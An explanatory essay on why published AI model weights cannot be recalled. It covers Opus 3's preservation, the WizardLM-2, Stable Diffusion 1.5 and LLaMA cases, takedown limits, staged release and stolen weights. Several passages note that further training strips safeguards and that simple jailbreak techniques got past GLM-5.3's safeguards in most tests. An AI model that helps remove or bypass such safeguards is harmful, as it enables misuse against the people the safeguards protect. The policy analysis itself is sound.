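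In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi praised Anthropic's promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He also thought much more remained to be done, especially to preserve some form of access to earlier models.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers can still use the model, and others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users loved it, and it made no similar promise for other models. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so an attacker would gain little from it compared with newer models. But Anthropic did not discuss how easily people could misuse Opus 3, apart from noting that it was the company's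 most aligned model at its release. If Anthropic extends such access to more recent models, it will also need to keep their safeguards up to date.

About 3.5% of the posts in which GPT-4o users made a demand called for the model's long-term preservation or for use independent of OpenAI, including the release of its weights. Releasing the weights would have let people keep GPT-4o permanently, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from moving conversations to a safer model or withdrawing GPT-4o if it proved more harmful than the company had thought.

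## Limiting harm after a model's weights have been distributed

Some GPT-4o users wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights. A developer that publishes weights can later delete its own download page, but not the copies other people have made. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can only make it harder to find and help limit the damage.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

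To run an open-weight model, a user downloads the files containing the weights and loads them into free software on their own computer or a rented server. The model then answers questions without contacting the developer and runs just as well with no internet connection. The files contain no account check or expiry date, and the developer usually does not know who has a copy.

Anyone with a model's weights can upload them again under another name, compress them to fit a smaller machine, or train the model further, which can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. In a joint report with a second committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one advanced Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but the provider can switch off only the copies it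 controls.

### Four models that stayed in circulation

Microsoft's researchers in China released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and the company withdrew it within hours. The researchers had built the largest version by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In an apology on April 16, which Android Authority reproduced, the team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure.

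By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a cloud company, had just started offering the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that mentions neither WizardLM nor Microsoft. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives results for the kind of test Microsoft's team had skipped. alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a re-upload on Hugging Face, is still online and shows 9,808 downloads in a month.

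The mistake probably did little harm. Microsoft withdrew the model because it had skipped a test, and nobody has shown that the model was more dangerous than the Mixtral model it was based on, which was already public. But the copies would have spread just as fast if the skipped test had checked whether the model could help people make biological weapons.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in 2022, had far longer to spread. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train such models. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, calling the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images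 removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public, so this explanation may be incomplete.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before Runway removed it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). That count probably includes repeated downloads by software, but it was the highest of any image generator on the site. Another site, Civitai, kept the model and hundreds of versions derived from it. Comfy-Org later uploaded an identical copy to Hugging Face, titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, to preserve the model for purposes such as testing old software.

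On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers.

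On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories (project pages), because users had copied the original and Meta alleged that most of the copies also infringed its rights. The notice came more than two weeks after the leak and did not affect copies shared over BitTorrent. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which suggests that it did not regard the leak as a disaster.

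Galactica differs from the other three because Meta closed only the public demo, in November 2022, and did not try to withdraw the model. Twelve days later, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code was still available for anyone to use.

### What removal from hosting sites achieves

Removing a model from the main sites mostly stops people who were not looking for it specifically. Suppose 10,000 people have a model when its developer removes it, and another 10,000 would have downloaded it each month. If nine in ten of those would-be downloaders give up when they find the page gone, 22,000 people will have the model after a year instead of 130,000, a reduction of 83%.

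Suppose that one in a hundred of all these people wants the model in order to harm someone, and that nine in ten of those would search until they found a copy. Removing the model would then reduce the number of them who have it after a year from 1,300 to 1,180, or by only 9%. If the hosting sites also found and deleted re-uploads, so that only half of the determined searchers succeeded, the number would fall to 640. Continued enforcement therefore matters much more than the first deletion, although the sites may have little incentive to keep it up.

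Sites can find exact copies of a file by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. Comfy-Org, for example, offers both an identical copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version in a more compact number format, which has a different hash but should produce nearly the same pictures. A site that blocked only the original file's hash would miss the compact version and any version that someone had trained further.

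Copyright notices have other limits. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days if the user objects, unless the owner goes to court. The guide also says that copyright generally does not protect facts, including data. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates from training data. Even if it does, Microsoft would have had a weak case over WizardLM-2, because the team had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it.

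Ownership can also be disputed. Before the child-abuse findings, Hugging Face had received a takedown request over Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face flagged a possible rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request. Safety withdrawals need a faster process. Sites could agree in advance to suspend a file when its publisher reports a serious danger, and settle the legal questions afterwards.

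### Cloud companies, licences and warnings

Cloud companies have more influence over large models than over small ones. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose safeguards the House committees discussed, needs at least 217 gigabytes to run. Few people own a computer that meets this minimum, so many will use a company that runs the model for them. That company could stop offering a dangerous model, or add filters and ban abusive customers as the developer of a hosted model would. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its users don't need such a company.

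Some cloud companies still offer models that their developers withdrew. Novita AI lists *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b* under Microsoft's name, and DeepInfra lists *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the image generator that Runway removed. Neither host necessarily did anything wrong, since Microsoft gave no evidence of a specific danger and Runway denied that it was acting on one. A developer that wants hosts to withdraw a model too has to tell them what is wrong with it. Even then, a customer who rents a bare machine and loads the weights privately may go unnoticed.

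Licence terms mostly restrain companies that worry about being sued. Meta's noncommercial licence did not stop someone from leaking LLaMA. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors and reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the files contain no mechanism for doing so. Developers can tighten the terms for new versions, and the House committees found that some Chinese companies now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But users who accepted the earlier terms can normally keep the version they have.

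A warning can reach honest users wherever they got the model, provided they know they are using it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. If Moonshot had announced a dangerous fault before then, Cursor's customers would not have known that it affected them. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would solve much of the problem. Attackers can also learn from a warning which model to download, so a developer should describe the remedy in more detail than the fault.

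### Safer replacements and defences against the harm

Offering a safer model works for users who don't want the fault. WizardLM-2's honest users, for example, would have lost nothing by moving to a tested version. A replacement can do little when some users want the fault or have built on the old model, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI said it had put strong safeguards into later versions, including filtered training data, and Hugging Face encouraged people to use a variant that suppresses inappropriate images. But version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face when Runway removed it.

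If attackers can keep the model, the remaining option is to make their attacks fail. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it expected other models to match its hacking abilities soon. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 was released about five months after Mythos Preview. Attackers cannot exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use, but many organisations install repairs slowly. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Withdrawing DeepSeek's models at that point would not have stopped an attacker who already had a copy.

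AI-generated nude images of real people need different defences. The article in IEEE Spectrum recommends removing the apps that generate them from app stores, blocking those apps in search results and asking payment companies to cut them off. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites offering such images. These measures work whichever model a service uses, and they target people who are harming others instead of everyone who has the weights. They don't stop people from making the images privately at home.

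### The House report on Chinese models

The two House committee chairmen's report of November 20, 2026 concerns a wider withdrawal, in which American organisations would stop using Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare it with the removal of telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's warning that replacing the models could also take several years and billions of dollars.

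Software is easier to replace than equipment on thousands of radio towers, and the companies' own evidence suggests that replacing individual models would be quicker. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb might need longer, since its adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and help summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

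The estimate of several years is more plausible for the whole economy, because somebody first has to find the models. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and its customers may do the same. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their accounts would list no supplier to investigate. The chairmen therefore have a good case for keeping records now, whatever the merits of their proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The records would also help if an American open-weight model turned out to have a dangerous fault.

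Banning American companies from using a model would not stop attackers from using it, because they have no reason to comply. A ban would protect organisations from faults or hidden behaviour in the models they use, but would not prevent another attack like the one on the South Korean banks.

### Staged release

A developer cannot undo the publication of weights, so it should do whatever testing it can beforehand. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and looks for faults at each one. The table shows a general scheme, not one company's procedure.

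| Stage | What the developer can still undo | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on its own machines | Everything, if security holds | How the model behaves with and without safeguards |
| Hosted access for vetted partners | All further use | Faults that appear in real work |
| Hosted access for the public | All further use | Jailbreaks and misuse on a large scale |
| Weights for approved researchers | Very little, if one of them leaks the files | What the researchers report |
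| Weights for everyone | Its own download page | Only what people choose to publish |

The LLaMA leak shows that a model can move from the fourth stage to the fifth within a week. In June 2023, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to prevent a leak. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API, or letting researchers use the model in a restricted environment run by Meta. Either would have kept the model under Meta's control, though researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights.

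Whether to wait before publishing a model's weights depends on what a period of hosted use is likely to reveal. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model has a serious fault, and that three months of hosted use would expose the fault half the time. Waiting avoids a 2% chance of publishing something dangerous, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 50 times as great as the benefit lost by publishing three months later. That is probably not the case for a small model that summarises documents, but it might well be for a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software.

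Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its protections first. It gave access to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It published the weights on August 28. In the company's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8, but it lagged behind at exploiting them.

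The two-week delay was too short for outsiders' findings to affect the decision. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment on September 17, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and hosted models like Claude have an advantage because users cannot remove their filters. But Z.ai could have commissioned similar tests before August 28, when bad results could still have changed its plans.

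Attackers can train away even strong refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to test the model in the form an attacker would use. The developer removes the refusals from a copy, trains that copy further on the dangerous subject, connects it to suitable tools and measures what it can do. OpenAI did this with the open-weight model that Altman had postponed in July 2025. It reported that copies trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking still fell short of o3, a hosted model it had not rated High in either subject. OpenAI published the weights that August. Attackers may find better training methods later, so a developer should leave a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous.

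If the altered copy is too dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights and offer the model only as a hosted service. Withholding prevents little if a comparable open-weight model already exists, so a developer in that position has good reason to publish. The first developer to reach a given level has much less reason to do so, even if somebody else will soon publish a similar model, because publishing permanently increases the capabilities available to every attacker. Defenders gained five months because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which others later matched.

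### Stolen weights

Withholding a model's weights protects people only until someone steals the weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to secure weights in the policies of 11 of 12 companies, all except the South Korean company Naver. Once a thief has a copy, the developer is in much the same position as one that has published its weights, and it may not know who has the copy. Shutting down its own service might then hurt only defenders, who could have used the model to find the flaws the thief is looking for.

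The developer should tell the authorities what the model can do without its safeguards, so likely targets can prepare. It can also ask cloud companies to look for the stolen files. A thief who wants to use the model secretly may keep it off public sites, which limits how many people can misuse it but makes the copy harder to find. If the thief publishes the weights, removing them from hosting sites has the same limits as in the other cases, though the developer has a much clearer legal claim.

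### What users gain from weights nobody can withdraw

Because distributed weights cannot be recalled, users who hold a copy are protected against losing access. When the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, a company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. Such a company can also keep using its model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its terms. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models in the United States without any commercial agreement with the developers. Running them there also greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

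The two senators who criticised Meta acknowledged other benefits of open models, which let a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, allow research that is difficult on closed systems, and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. The House chairmen want the United States to build its own open-weight models, which would be just as hard to recall, so they evidently regard the Chinese models' origin as a bigger problem than the fact that nobody can recall them.

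Users who run their own copies of a model give up some protection. A developer that hosts its model can block a new jailbreak for every customer in an afternoon, whereas each organisation with its own copy must learn of the problem and install a fix itself. An organisation with a capable security team may be willing to do this, but a small business that downloaded a model to save money may never hear about the problem.

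Ordinary open-weight models could provide most of the protection against suddenly losing access to a hosted model. An electricity company that uses a hosted model could keep an open-weight one as a fallback for essential tasks such as sorting fault reports, and test it regularly. Developers would need to publish good general models for this, but not models that can hack into banks' computer systems.
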